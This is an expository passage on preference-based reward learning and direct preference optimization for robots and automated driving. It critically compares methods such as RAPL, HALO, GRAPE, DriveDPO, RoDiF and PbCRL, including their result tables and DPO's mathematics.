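A reward model that works from images can base its scores on many more irrelevant details, including the background and the robot's own arm. It usually needs many labels to learn which details matter, and those are slow to collect on a real robot. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) needed about a day to collect 200 rankings for one task.

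RAPL uses the human labels only to teach a vision network which visual features matter. A person ranks three videos, and training adjusts the network until its representation of the best video is closer to that of the second-best than to that of the worst. To score a new run, the program matches the run's frames to those of a video that shows preferred behaviour, and gives a higher reward for a closer match.

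In simulation, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, RAPL's reward produced a policy that succeeded about 70% of the time, similar to one trained on the true reward. With 25 rankings, the success rate was still about 45%. An ordinary reward model trained with 150 labels produced policies that succeeded roughly 10% of the time at best, probably because the model responded strongly to the arm and the background. RAPL also had ten expert demonstrations to match against. The policies in these simulations received exact positions instead of images, so only the reward depended on vision.

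Tian and colleagues then tried three tasks on a real arm: lifting a cup by its handle, picking up a bag of chips by the edge, and placing a fork in a bowl while holding its handle. For each task, they trained RAPL on 20 human rankings and used its reward to produce 200 more rankings automatically. They trained the policy on those with direct preference optimization, which learns directly from rankings, without reinforcement learning. The user then judged the robot's behaviour in 15 starting arrangements per task. The table gives the share judged good.

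| Source of the training rankings | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 rankings labelled by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, from 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary reward model, from 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward model, from 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The claim that RAPL needs five times fewer human labels comes from comparing 20 rankings with 100. It is consistent with the results for the cup and the chips, but RAPL did worse than hand labelling with the fork. A difference of 0.1 is only one or two runs, so none of these gaps is precise. It is also unclear whether 50 hand-labelled rankings would have worked as well as 100. If so, the saving would be smaller. RAPL's advantage over an ordinary reward model trained on the same 20 rankings is more convincing, because it appears in all three tasks.

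*FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) also uses reinforcement learning, but with a different kind of policy. A *diffusion policy* starts with random numbers and refines them over many steps into a short sequence of actions. *FDPP* treats each refinement as a separate decision, and reinforcement learning makes refinements that lead to high-scoring actions more likely. For each preference, the reward model learned from 1,024 pairs of single moments rather than pairs of whole runs.

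In one simulated task, the robot pushed a T-shaped block to a target, and people wanted it to stay out of one corner of the workspace. The base policy avoided that corner in none of its runs, and the aligned policy avoided it in all of them. The paper labels these figures as the share of runs *entering* the corner, but they match its description of the behaviour only if they show the share avoiding it. In the other task, the robot stacked two blocks, and people wanted them either better centred or better aligned. The final offset fell from 3.9 cm to 0.9 cm, and the final angle between the blocks fell from 33° to 21°.

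The effect on task success depended on whether the preference suited the task. In stacking, where neater stacks are also more stable, success rose from 88% to 92% with the centring preference and to 96% with the alignment preference. In pushing, avoiding the corner forced a detour, and success fell from 98% to 90% while the average run grew from 58 steps to 120. A developer who tested only the stacking preferences might have concluded that aligning a policy with preferences improves performance in general.

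*FDPP* penalised the new policy for giving actions very different probabilities from those the base policy gave them, measured by KL divergence, rather than adding a task reward to the learned score. The policy forgot how to push the block when the penalty was small and hardly changed when it was large. The penalty therefore does the same job as the 1 − λ in the mixed reward, and developers have to tune it too. *FDPP*'s penalty worked, although the one Tien and colleagues tried had failed. One likely reason is that *FDPP* started from a policy that could already do the task and kept the new policy close to it.

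*FDPP* has two limits as evidence about cameras. All its tests took place in simulation, and only the pushing policy worked from images.

*HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025), which preceded *CHOP*, learned a reward for a real mobile robot from its forward-facing camera. People looked at recorded frames and answered five yes-or-no questions: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or behaving badly. A program then ranked a grid of possible actions, putting the driver's recorded action first and favouring the directions that the answers allowed. If the person had flagged danger, the program instead put a slower, sharply turning action first. The reward model learned from these rankings using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options.

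Most recordings of human drivers contain no mistakes, so the researchers added about 100 short recordings that would have ended in a collision or other unsafe behaviour if the robot had continued. Unlike the pairs in *EnQuery*, these recordings give the reward model direct examples of what to avoid.

They then trained policies on recorded data with either the learned reward or a handwritten reward based on laser-measured distances to obstacles. The table shows how many of ten real runs reached the goal without a collision. IQL is one of the algorithms in the *SPLC* comparison, and TD3+BC is a simpler algorithm that stays close to the recorded actions. The planner is a conventional program that picks a safe speed and direction from laser readings.

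| Method | Outdoors, with a crosswalk | Low light | Hallway with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, handwritten reward | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| IQL, *HALO* reward | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| TD3+BC, handwritten reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TD3+BC, *HALO* reward | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Planner alone | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Planner with *HALO* reward added | 7 | 7 | 4 |

With IQL, the learned reward did far better than the handwritten one in low light and in the hallway. The outdoor difference, eight successes against five, could be due to chance. The planner alone matched or slightly beat the best learned policy in both outdoor scenes, but it failed in the hallway because lasers pass through glass. Adding the learned reward to the planner helped in the hallway and may have hurt elsewhere. The results therefore support the claim that a reward learned from camera images can account for obstacles that a laser misses.

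It is harder to say how much of this comes from human preferences. The recorded driver's action usually ranked first, so the reward model also learned to imitate the driver. Seneviratne and colleagues count collisions and failures to arrive together and give no clearance figures, so the results don't show whether the robot hit fewer things or only got stuck less often.

The robot sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned back into it once the obstacle had left the camera's view. It also misjudged its own width, perhaps because the recordings came from robots of different sizes. Of the versions saved at different points in training, one did better outdoors and another did better around people indoors. A single average would hide such differences, which is a reason to test each saved version in every type of scene.

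### Policies that take the preference as an input

All the methods so far build one set of preferences into the policy. If the user changes their mind, or a hospital robot moves to a warehouse, developers have to train it again. *FLoRA* (2025) reduces part of this work by adding a small set of adjustable numbers to an existing reward model and leaving its original weights alone, so that new preferences don't overwrite what it had learned. Developers still have to retrain the policy. *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead produces policies that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that none could do better on the preferences without doing worse on the task, or the reverse. With a set of these policies, developers can choose a balance after seeing the behaviour instead of guessing λ beforehand.

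A single policy can also handle all balances between preferences. Its network receives the preference weights as an extra input, alongside the robot's sensor readings, and each training run uses different weights. After training, changing the weights changes the robot's behaviour immediately.

Choi, Dance and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference*, did this for seven settings, including top speed, acceleration and the penalty for getting within a few seconds of hitting another robot. They then looked for good settings by comparing pairs of runs in the same scene with different settings, and trained a small network to predict which settings people would like. Choosing seven numbers this way takes far less data than learning a reward for every state.

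A single network that covers many settings might perform worse on each than a policy trained for that setting alone. Choi and colleagues compared their adjustable policy with nine fixed-setting policies in three simulated environments. The adjustable policy earned more reward in 12 of the 27 comparisons, so it was roughly competitive, though the results varied widely in both directions.

One of the seven settings is the penalty for a collision or an emergency stop, which can be set as low as zero. People comparing short runs without collisions could easily choose a low value, because the runs wouldn't show its effect. A separate rule stops the robot when a collision is less than a second away, but the policy might learn to rely on that rule.

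In *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, De Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024) kept safety outside the user's control by fixing the weight of the reward for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions at one. The user's weights set the balance between three styles: keeping away from the person, arriving quickly and following a demonstrated path. For example, weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 put the most emphasis on distance, less on speed and none on the demonstration.

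Each style can cost the robot between 0 and 10 points per step, which partly solves the problem of unknown scales. But equal ranges don't mean equal influence. The time penalty is 10 points on every step. The distance penalty applies only within 2 m of the person, and follows this formula, where d is the distance in metres:

penalty = 10 × (d − 2)² / (2 − 0.3)²

This comes to about 3.5 points at 1 m and about 0.9 at 1.5 m. With equal weights, the time penalty therefore counts for far more over a whole run, so a user who sets both to 0.5 may get a robot that mostly hurries.

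A fixed weight on collisions doesn't rule them out either, because the collision penalty is one term in a sum and other terms can outweigh it. The robot loses 1,000 points for a collision, but the style penalties can add up to 3,000 over a run of 300 steps. It also earns 125 points for each metre of progress towards the goal, which ordinarily makes it worth continuing.

Few people can express their preferences as a list of weights. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) lets them use ordinary sentences instead. A vision-language model describes the scene, a language model turns the person's request into a written rule, such as keeping away from people in the kitchen, and a second language model converts the relevant rules into four weights for the navigation policy. The three stages take about 19 seconds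 in total, during which the policy keeps running on the old weights.

They tested the system on a real robot, with five runs per condition. When they asked it to keep as far from people as possible, its distance from them, averaged over whole runs, rose from 1.01 m to 1.25 m in an office, from 1.42 m to 2.01 m in a home kitchen and from 0.94 m to 1.23 m in a supermarket. The robot also slowed down in all three places, including from 0.24 to 0.09 m/s in the kitchen.

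The kitchen results show why each weight needs its own comparison. When the researchers asked for the shortest route instead, the robot took a shorter path, but its average distance from the person was still 1.94 m and its speed was again 0.09 m/s. So most of the extra distance appeared even when they hadn't asked for it. It may have come from something both conditions shared, such as the lower speed or a change in the other weights.

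A policy of this kind is limited to the styles its designers thought of. A reward model might learn that people dislike being approached from behind, but no weighting of distance, speed and route length can express that preference. The policy must also be safe at every combination of weights, not just those demonstrated. Sethuraman and colleagues warn that the vision-language model may wrongly report that nobody is present, which would change the weights unexpectedly. Developers should therefore test the policy around people with the weights it would receive in an empty room.

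## Fine-tuning the policy directly on preference pairs

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model. It adjusts the policy so that the preferred trajectory in each pair becomes more likely than it was under the base policy, and the rejected one less likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for language models, and Tian and colleagues used it to train their cup, fork and chips policies. DPO needs no new robot runs during training, but developers can't examine a reward model's scores before training the policy.

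### From a reward to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the same goal as *FDPP*, which is to score highly without straying far from the base policy. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average score − β × KL divergence from the base policy

The KL divergence is the measure of drift that *FDPP* penalised, and β sets its price. The best policy for this goal has an exact formula. For a trajectory A with score R_A,

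new probability of A = base probability of A × exp(R_A / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities in that scene add up to 1.

Suppose the base policy passes a person closely 80% of the time and widely 20% of the time, and the scores are 1 for the close pass and 2 for the wide one. With β = 1, the formula gives the close pass a weight of 0.8 × 2.72 = 2.17 and the wide pass a weight of 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48, so wide passes rise to 40%. With β = 10 they rise only to 22%, and with β = 0.1 they rise to almost 100%. If the base policy never passes widely, the wide pass has a weight of zero whatever its score.

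Developers can't use this formula as it stands, because they don't know the scores. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the score through the two policies:

R_A = β × log(new probability of A / base probability of A) + β × log Z

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores. Z is the same for all trajectories that start in the same scene, so it cancels. If A is the preferred trajectory and B the rejected one, the loss is

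loss = −log σ(β × [log ratio of A − log ratio of B])

The log ratio is log(new probability / base probability), and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. This is the same loss used to train a reward model, except that the policy's probabilities replace the reward model's scores.

Pairing trajectories from the same scene also lets Z cancel. If the scenes differ, each trajectory has its own Z, and the loss no longer matches the original objective.

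### The loss for one pair

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the robot's actions and of the world's responses to them. The world's response to an action does not depend on which policy chose it, so the response probabilities cancel in the ratio. The log ratio of a trajectory is therefore the sum of the log ratios of its actions. The table shows a made-up pair of three-step runs partway through training.

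| Step | Wide pass: base | Wide pass: new | Log ratio | Close pass: base | Close pass: new | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| **Sum** | | | **0.59** | | | **−0.43** |

The difference between the sums is 1.02. With β = 1, the predicted probability that the person prefers the wide pass is 74%, and the loss is 0.31. With β = 0.1, the prediction is 53% and the loss is 0.64. Before training, the two policies are identical, so every log ratio is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69.

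Each update makes the actions of the wide pass more likely and those of the close pass less likely. As in training a reward model, the update is larger when the prediction is further off. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause a language model's output to degenerate.

### What β does and why the base policy stays in the loss

A small β lets the policy move further from the base policy before the loss becomes small. The predicted probability of a choice reaches 95% when β times the difference in log ratios is 2.94, so the difference must be 2.94 with β = 1 and 29.4 with β = 0.1.

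The required change in each action's probability depends on the length of the runs. If a difference of 29.4 is spread evenly over two runs of 100 steps, each action's probability changes by about 15%. Over two runs of three steps, it changes by a factor of more than 100. A β that worked for long runs may therefore be far too small for short ones.

The loss compares the new policy's probabilities with the base policy's, so that it measures how much training has changed them. In the example, the base policy gives the close pass a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 43%, and the wide pass only 9%. A long run also has a lower probability than a short one because it multiplies more numbers. Dividing by the base policy's probabilities removes both effects, so the two runs in every pair start out equal. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the base policy and run it alongside the new one throughout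 training.

### *GRAPE*: trajectory DPO on a robot arm

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, applied the trajectory form of DPO to OpenVLA, after first fine-tuning the model on demonstrations. OpenVLA builds each action from a fixed set of symbols, much as a language model builds a sentence, so a program can read off the probability of every action. The method repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy five times on each task.
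2. Use a vision-language model to split the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it to a bowl and dropping it, and mark key points such as the positions of obstacles.
3. Have the language model GPT-4o write cost functions for each stage. One example adds a cost whenever the gripper comes within 0.1, presumably metres, of an obstacle's key point.
4. Score each run on three things: whether it succeeded, how low its costs were and how probable it was under the policy that produced it.
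5. Pair the best run of each task with the worst, and train on the pairs.

No human compares the runs. The success term and the costs at least describe behaviour people would want, but the third term favours whatever the policy was already likely to do. *NeurRAFT* (2026) also avoids human labels. It tunes a motion planner for robot arms on pairs that the planner generates and a program ranks by clearance.

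The example cost function also measures clearance from only one point on the gripper, so it would miss the robot's elbow or a carried object hitting something.

The published weights may differ from those used to produce the results. A success adds 2 points to a run's score. The costs enter as a number that is between 0 and 1 in the published examples and is multiplied by 0.01, so avoiding obstacles could add at most 0.01 points. Yet Zhang and colleagues state that the three terms contribute about equally. They also found that leaving out the costs lowered average success in simulation from 43.1% to 36.8%, a surprisingly large effect for such a small term.

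For the real robot, the researchers ran 15 tasks five times each and kept 30 of the 75 trajectories for preference training. In 300 real test runs over 30 tasks, the aligned policy succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 32.3% for the base policy and 39.3% for a policy trained with DPO on single-step preferences. In simulation, most of the gain came early, with average success at 43.1% after the first round of preference training and 44.9% after the third.

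Zhang and colleagues then changed the cost settings to make versions for safety, efficiency and task completion.

| Policy | Collisions, simulation | Success, simulation | Collisions, real | Success, real | Steps per run, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 66.5% | 27.5% | 53.3% | 34.6% | 142 |
| Safety | 46.0% | 37.0% | 29.8% | 54.3% | 146 |
| Efficiency | 57.5% | 38.5% | 58.5% | 51.7% | 126 |
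| Task completion | 59.5% | 42.5% | 38.6% | 58.5% | 132 |

The paper's headline result is a 37.44% reduction in collision rates for the safety version. This is the average of the relative reductions in simulation (30.8%) and on the real robot (44.0%). The rates fell by 20.5 percentage points in simulation and 23.5 on the real robot, which still collided in almost a third of runs.

Much of that improvement didn't depend on preferring safer runs. The task-completion version cut collisions on the real robot by 14.7 points, nearly two-thirds of the safety version's reduction, probably because a policy that grasps and places objects more reliably also knocks fewer things over. The safety version's collision rate was 8.8 points lower than the task-completion version's on the real robot and 13.5 points lower in simulation. These differences are a better estimate of what the safety costs added.

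The efficiency version shortened real runs but raised their collision rate from 53.3% to 58.5%, although collisions fell in simulation. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many runs these rates are based on. Even with 300 runs per policy, a five-point rise could easily be due to chance. The safety version's 23.5-point fall would be hard to attribute to chance with 50 or more runs per policy.

### *DriveDPO*: rejecting plans that only look human

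In *GRAPE*, the best and worst runs of a task may differ in many ways. In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose the rejected example in each pair more carefully, to correct a particular fault of driving policies trained by imitation.

A policy trained by imitation learns to minimise its distance from the path a human driver took, but two plans equally far from that path can carry very different risks. Suppose the driver brakes and stops 5 m behind a lorry. Imitation penalises a plan that stops 6 m earlier as much as one that stops 6 m later, although the first is safe and the second hits the lorry.

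The policy in *DriveDPO* chooses from a menu of 8,192 four-second trajectories, which the researchers made by grouping recorded human driving. It gives every item on the menu a probability, so DPO applies directly. In the first stage, training matches these probabilities to a target that combines closeness to the human path with a safety score from the NAVSIM driving simulator. The NAVSIM score is

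collision score × road score × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

The collision score falls when the car causes a collision, and the road score falls when it leaves the drivable area. The formula multiplies by both, so a zero on either makes the whole score zero.

For the DPO stage, the program draws 1,024 trajectories from the policy and takes the one with the best combined score as preferred. Among the trajectories with a safety score below 0.3, Shang and colleagues reject the one closest to the human path. They don't simply reject the trajectory with the worst score because it is often an absurd plan from which the policy has little to learn. In the lorry example, their method would reject a plan that brakes slightly too late rather than one that swerves off the road. They also tried rejecting the unsafe trajectory closest to the preferred one.

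| Training | Collision score | Road score | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| DPO, worst trajectory rejected | 98.4 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| DPO, unsafe and near the preferred one | 98.1 | 98.2 | 94.2 | 84.3 | 89.7 |
| DPO, unsafe and near the human path | 98.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

The DPO stage raised the overall score by 1.2 points, with 0.5 from training on ordinary pairs and another 0.7 from choosing better rejected trajectories. The paper's text describes the whole 1.2 points as a gain over ordinary pairs, but its own numbers put that gain at 0.7. The collision score rose by 0.6 points. If each scene is scored as pass or fail, that is about 70 more scenes without an at-fault collision out of roughly 12,000.

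Some of the gain may come from longer training. The DPO stage ran for 10 passes through the data after the first stage's 30, and kept the first stage's loss as an extra term. A model trained for 10 more passes without DPO would have been a fairer baseline. The test is also circular in the way the *SPLC* rules were, because the NAVSIM score was used both to choose the pairs and to grade the result. Other road users in NAVSIM don't react to the car. Shang and colleagues also tested the finished policy in a simulator where they do, but didn't test a version without DPO there.

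### Diffusion policies and the missing probability

DPO needs the probability of each action, which is impractical to compute for a diffusion policy. The policy generates an action through a chain of random refinements, and many different chains can end in the same action, so computing the action's probability would require adding up the probabilities of all those chains.

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) avoids calculating the total by treating each refinement as a separate decision, as *FDPP* did for reinforcement learning. The network predicts the centre of a bell curve for each refinement, and the refined value is drawn at random from that curve, so the probability of a single refinement is easy to calculate. The log ratio for an action is then the sum of the log ratios of its refinements. The tests used between 4 and 20 refinements per action.

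This gives the probability of one particular chain of intermediate values, so developers have to save those values whenever the robot runs. A human correction has no such chain, so the method is best suited to pairs in which both runs come from the policy itself.

*FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stand-in for an action's probability that also works for human corrections. Its policies use *flow matching*, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction and speed to move random numbers towards an action. The method mixes a recorded action with noise and measures how far the network's predicted movement is from the correct one, treating a smaller error as a higher probability. Vatsa and colleagues object that approximations of this kind bias the result. Another flow-matching method, *PrT-Flow* (2026), computes the probability of the final action directly, but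 for reinforcement learning rather than DPO.

*RoDiF* also has to connect a label on a whole run to single actions. It compares the preferred and rejected runs action by action, in order, and assumes that the preferred run's action is always the better one. This assumption is rough because a good run can contain a poor move, and because after the first action the two robots are usually in different states, where the scores no longer cancel neatly.

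### Training with mistaken labels

The standard DPO loss keeps growing as the policy contradicts a label more strongly, so a few wrong labels can have a large effect on the policy. *RoDiF* limits that effect. It scores each comparison from 0 to 1 by how well the policy agrees with the label, then adds up the scores. Once the total passes a set share of the maximum, training does little to make the policy satisfy the remaining labels. The parameter γ determines that share. With γ = 0.3, the policy has to agree with about 70% of the labels and can contradict the rest.

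Vatsa and colleagues tested this on five simulated robot-arm tasks. For each task they picked one way of succeeding, such as passing obstacles on the left, and labelled every run of that kind as preferred over every run of the other kind. They then reversed some labels at random. The table shows how often the robot behaved in the preferred way and how often it completed the task.

| Task | Preferred way: base | No wrong labels | 30% wrong | Success: base | No wrong labels | 30% wrong |
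|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20% | 88% | 84% | 78% | 88% | 84% |
| Pushing blocks | 20% | 68% | 66% | 58% | 53% | 54% |
| Sorting blocks | 23% | 38% | 33% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| Aligning a box | 82% | 90% | 86% | 5% | 12% | 8% |
| Stacking blocks | 26% | 52% | 41% | 23% | 29% | 27% |

*RoDiF* substantially changed the policy's behavior in four of the tasks, even with many wrong labels. Standard DPO did about as well with correct labels, but *RoDiF*'s advantage grew with the share of wrong labels. Success rates changed little. The rise from 78% to 88% in avoiding obstacles suggests fewer collisions, but Vatsa and colleagues didn't count collisions separately, and with 100 test runs the difference could be due to chance.

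Real labeling mistakes may be harder to handle than these artificial ones. In the obstacle task, 20 preferred and 20 rejected runs made 400 pairs, so each run appeared in 20 of them. With 30% of the labels reversed, a typical preferred run still won 14 of its 20 comparisons. Human mistakes are more likely to cluster, for instance when a camera angle makes a close pass look wide. For two tasks, the researchers also adjusted γ to the error rate they had created, which a developer wouldn't know. For the other three, they used 0.45 throughout.

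The test of β on the obstacle task, with 20% of the labels wrong, matches the theory. With β = 1 the policy kept its old behavior, and with very small values it changed so much that its movements became rough and it hit obstacles. The best value was 0.1, but three of the other tasks used 0.005.

### Collapse without an imitation term

The rough movements at low β point to a weakness in DPO itself. Wu and colleagues explain that the loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so training can lower it while making both trajectories less likely. If the new policy makes the preferred trajectory twice as likely as before and the rejected one a fifth as likely, the difference in log ratios is 2.30. If it instead makes the preferred trajectory half as likely and the rejected one a twentieth as likely, the difference is still 2.30 and the loss is the same. But in the second case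 the lost probability goes to other actions, which nobody has judged and which may make no sense for a robot.

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, show how bad this can get in automated driving. In a side study published in October 2026, they trained a small set of extra weights on top of a diffusion planner. The preferred half of each pair was the recorded path of the car. The rejected half came from versions of the planner that the researchers had fine-tuned on a handwritten reward, and broke at least one rule of safe or comfortable driving. The loss had two parts:

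loss = (1 − w) × DPO loss + w × squared distance from the preferred path

With w = 0 (plain DPO), the planner's mean predicted speed rose from 4 m/s to 46.6 m/s (about 168 km/h), while the researchers' test vehicle is limited to 40 km/h. Median *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, rose from 0.8 to 3,627 m/s³. In all 500 held-out scenes, the plan broke at least one hard safety rule, one careful-driving rule and one comfort rule. The collapse recurred when Li and colleagues repeated the training from other random starting points.

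A modest imitation term prevented it. With w = 0.1, 53.3% of plans still broke a comfort rule, compared with 0.8% for the base planner. With w at 0.5 or more, 0% to 13% did, depending on the other settings. The best version used w = 0.5 and broke no comfort or hard safety rules in the 500 scenes. The right w depends on the scales of the two parts, as λ does in a mixed reward, so 0.5 is only a starting point for another robot.

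The DPO loss and the share of pairs that the policy ranks correctly can't reliably reveal such a collapse, because both depend only on the difference between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected trajectories. Developers should also track the log ratio of the preferred trajectories alone. If it keeps falling, the policy is moving away from the behaviour people chose. Comparing the policy's speed, acceleration and jerk on new scenes with the base policy's shows whether its actions still make physical sense.

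As with collision rates, a policy can pass these checks by hardly moving. Li and colleagues trained a planner on a reward, and in a real test the car drove at no more than 0.23 m/s for 72 m and then stopped. It broke none of the rules, so the researchers added a check for progress. Their rules for careful driving did not help compare planners, because 97% of the base planner's plans already broke at least one.

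Other methods limit changes to the policy differently. *FlowPRO* combines an imitation term with a penalty that grows when either log ratio moves away from zero in either direction. It had the highest success rate of the five methods Wu and colleagues compared on four two-armed tasks. *DriveDPO* keeps its first-stage loss and adds a KL penalty. Seneviratne and colleagues' *CHOP* avoids the problem by imitating only the preferred trajectory.

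Training with plain DPO doesn't always collapse. *GRAPE*'s published loss has no imitation term, and its policies still improved. This may be because *GRAPE* paired the policy's own runs, while both examples in each driving pair came from other sources. When the pairs don't come from the base policy, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training that policy to imitate the preferred examples. Nobody has tested whether this would have prevented the driving planner's collapse.

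Preventing the collapse also didn't make the planner safer than before. Li and colleagues tested this by inserting a simulated vehicle that cut in front of the car, moved out of its lane or braked hard ahead, and measuring how often the planned path led to a collision.

| Planner | Cutting in | Moving out | Braking hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base planner | 17.0% | 0.2% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuned on a reward | 39.8% | 4.5% | 67.0% |
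| DPO with imitation | 18.5% | 1.0% | 53.5% |
| The same, plus 500 pairs from dangerous scenes | 17.1% | 0% | 51.1% |

DPO with imitation looks much safer than the reward-trained planner, but it had slightly more collisions than the base planner in all three situations. Its original preference pairs came from roads with almost no other traffic, so they contained nothing about reacting to another car. Adding pairs from dangerous scenes brought its collisions roughly level with the base planner's when a vehicle cut in, but not when one braked hard. In the added braking examples, the preferred path limited braking to 4 m/s² for passenger comfort, while the vehicle ahead braked at almost 10 m/s².

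## Keeping collision avoidance out of the trade-off

A preference label can't mark a trade-off as unacceptable. If collisions are only one term in a score, a strong enough preference for speed can outweigh them, as may have happened with *GRAPE*'s efficiency version on the real robot. Developers can instead impose a *constraint*, a limit that the policy must meet even when breaking it would raise the score. They can also leave the policy unchanged and add a safety filter that changes its dangerous actions.

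### A weighted score and a limit

Suppose two delivery policies have these results.

| | Quick policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score per run | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Collision rate | 4% | 1% |
| Score after losing 20 points per collision | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Collision rate within a 2% limit? | No | Yes |

The weighted score ranks the quick policy first, but the 2% limit rules it out. A penalty above 33 points per collision would reverse that ranking. If the preference scores doubled, the penalty would have to exceed 67 points, while the limit would stay the same.

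A limit also has drawbacks. A policy earns no credit for staying well below it, so a third policy with a score of 7.1 and a collision rate of 1.9% would beat the careful one. Someone also has to choose the limit, which is 2% here.

Training programs often enforce a limit with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight that the program adjusts during training. The policy maximises

average score − λ × (average cost − limit)

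where λ is the multiplier and the cost here is the collision rate. After each round, the program updates λ:

new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − limit), but never below zero

Suppose λ starts at 20 and the step size is 100. The quick policy is 0.02 over the limit, so λ rises by 2 each round. After seven rounds λ reaches 34, and the careful policy scores higher than the quick one. The careful policy is under the limit, so λ then starts to fall. A real policy changes gradually instead of jumping between two versions, so it tends to settle close to the limit and use most of the collisions it is allowed.

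### Learning the limit from comparisons

People may find it hard to write down the cost that a limit applies to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) proposed PbCRL, which learns the cost from labels. For each pair of runs, a judge says which is safer and whether each one is safe enough. A network then learns a cost for every step, so that the total should be above zero for an unsafe run and below zero for a safe one.

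The ordinary Bradley–Terry model learns the order of the runs, but whether a policy meets a limit on average cost also depends on how bad the worst runs are. Suppose nine runs have 10 collisions each and a tenth has 150. The average is 24, which breaks a limit of 20. A model could put all ten runs in the right order but give the last one a cost of 60 instead of 150. The average would then be 15, and the policy would pass during training. Li and colleagues argue that safety costs are often *heavy-tailed*, meaning a few runs are far worse than the rest, because a robot that has just hit something is more likely to get into further trouble.

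PbCRL adds a *dead zone* of width δ above the boundary. Training pushes the cost of unsafe runs past δ instead of just past zero. If C is a run's learned cost, the losses are

loss for a safe run = −log σ(−C)

loss for an unsafe run = −log σ(C − δ)

For an unsafe run with a cost of 0.5, the loss is 0.47 without a dead zone and 0.97 with δ = 1. The dead zone makes the gradient towards a higher cost about 65% stronger. Comparisons between two runs still use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

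Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone raises the costs of unsafe runs, but not that it raises them to the right values. In their tests, δ = 1 worked best and δ = 2 made the policy too cautious. During training, the program adjusts δ to bring the share of runs it predicts to be unsafe closer to the share the judge called unsafe.

In three of the tests, a small simulated robot had to reach targets, push an object or press buttons among obstacles. The table gives average collisions per run of 1,000 steps, with the task reward in brackets.

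| Task | Limit | True costs known | PbCRL | Plain Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) |
| Pushing | 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) |
| Buttons | 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) |

Plain Bradley–Terry exceeded the limit by 20% to 35% in these tasks, and also in two of three further tasks with speed limits. PbCRL stayed within the limit on average in all six tasks, but the spread between repeated trainings suggests that some individual policies exceeded it. In the pushing task, PbCRL also earned a third less reward than the policy trained on the true costs.

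The cost model's accuracy did not predict which policy would meet the collision limit. In the button task, the plain model was 82% accurate and PbCRL's was 80%, but the plain model's policy had 27% more collisions than the limit allowed.

These limits allowed an average of 20 to 40 collisions per run, so the results are weak evidence about robots that must almost never collide. The labels also contained no errors, because a program produced them from the true costs. Of the 20,000 labels, 2,000 came from the new policy's own runs. When Li and colleagues left out these later labels, collisions rose to 22.7 in reaching and 37.5 in pushing, above both limits.

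### Preferences and safety labels in one objective

PbCRL trains a cost model first, and any errors in that model carry over to the policy. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) skips the cost model with PreSa, which trains the policy directly on recorded segments, much as DPO does. People label which of two segments does the task better and, separately, whether each one is safe.

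PreSa scores each segment by how much more probable it is under the new policy than under a reference policy. Safe segments should score high and unsafe ones low, and the score gives a probability that the policy has classified the segment correctly. Training minimises

preference loss + ν × (target − average probability of correct classification)

where ν is the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose people prefer a segment in which the robot hurries past someone, but also label it unsafe. The preference loss makes the segment more probable and the safety term makes it less probable. While the average is below the target, ν keeps rising, which gives the safety labels more influence.

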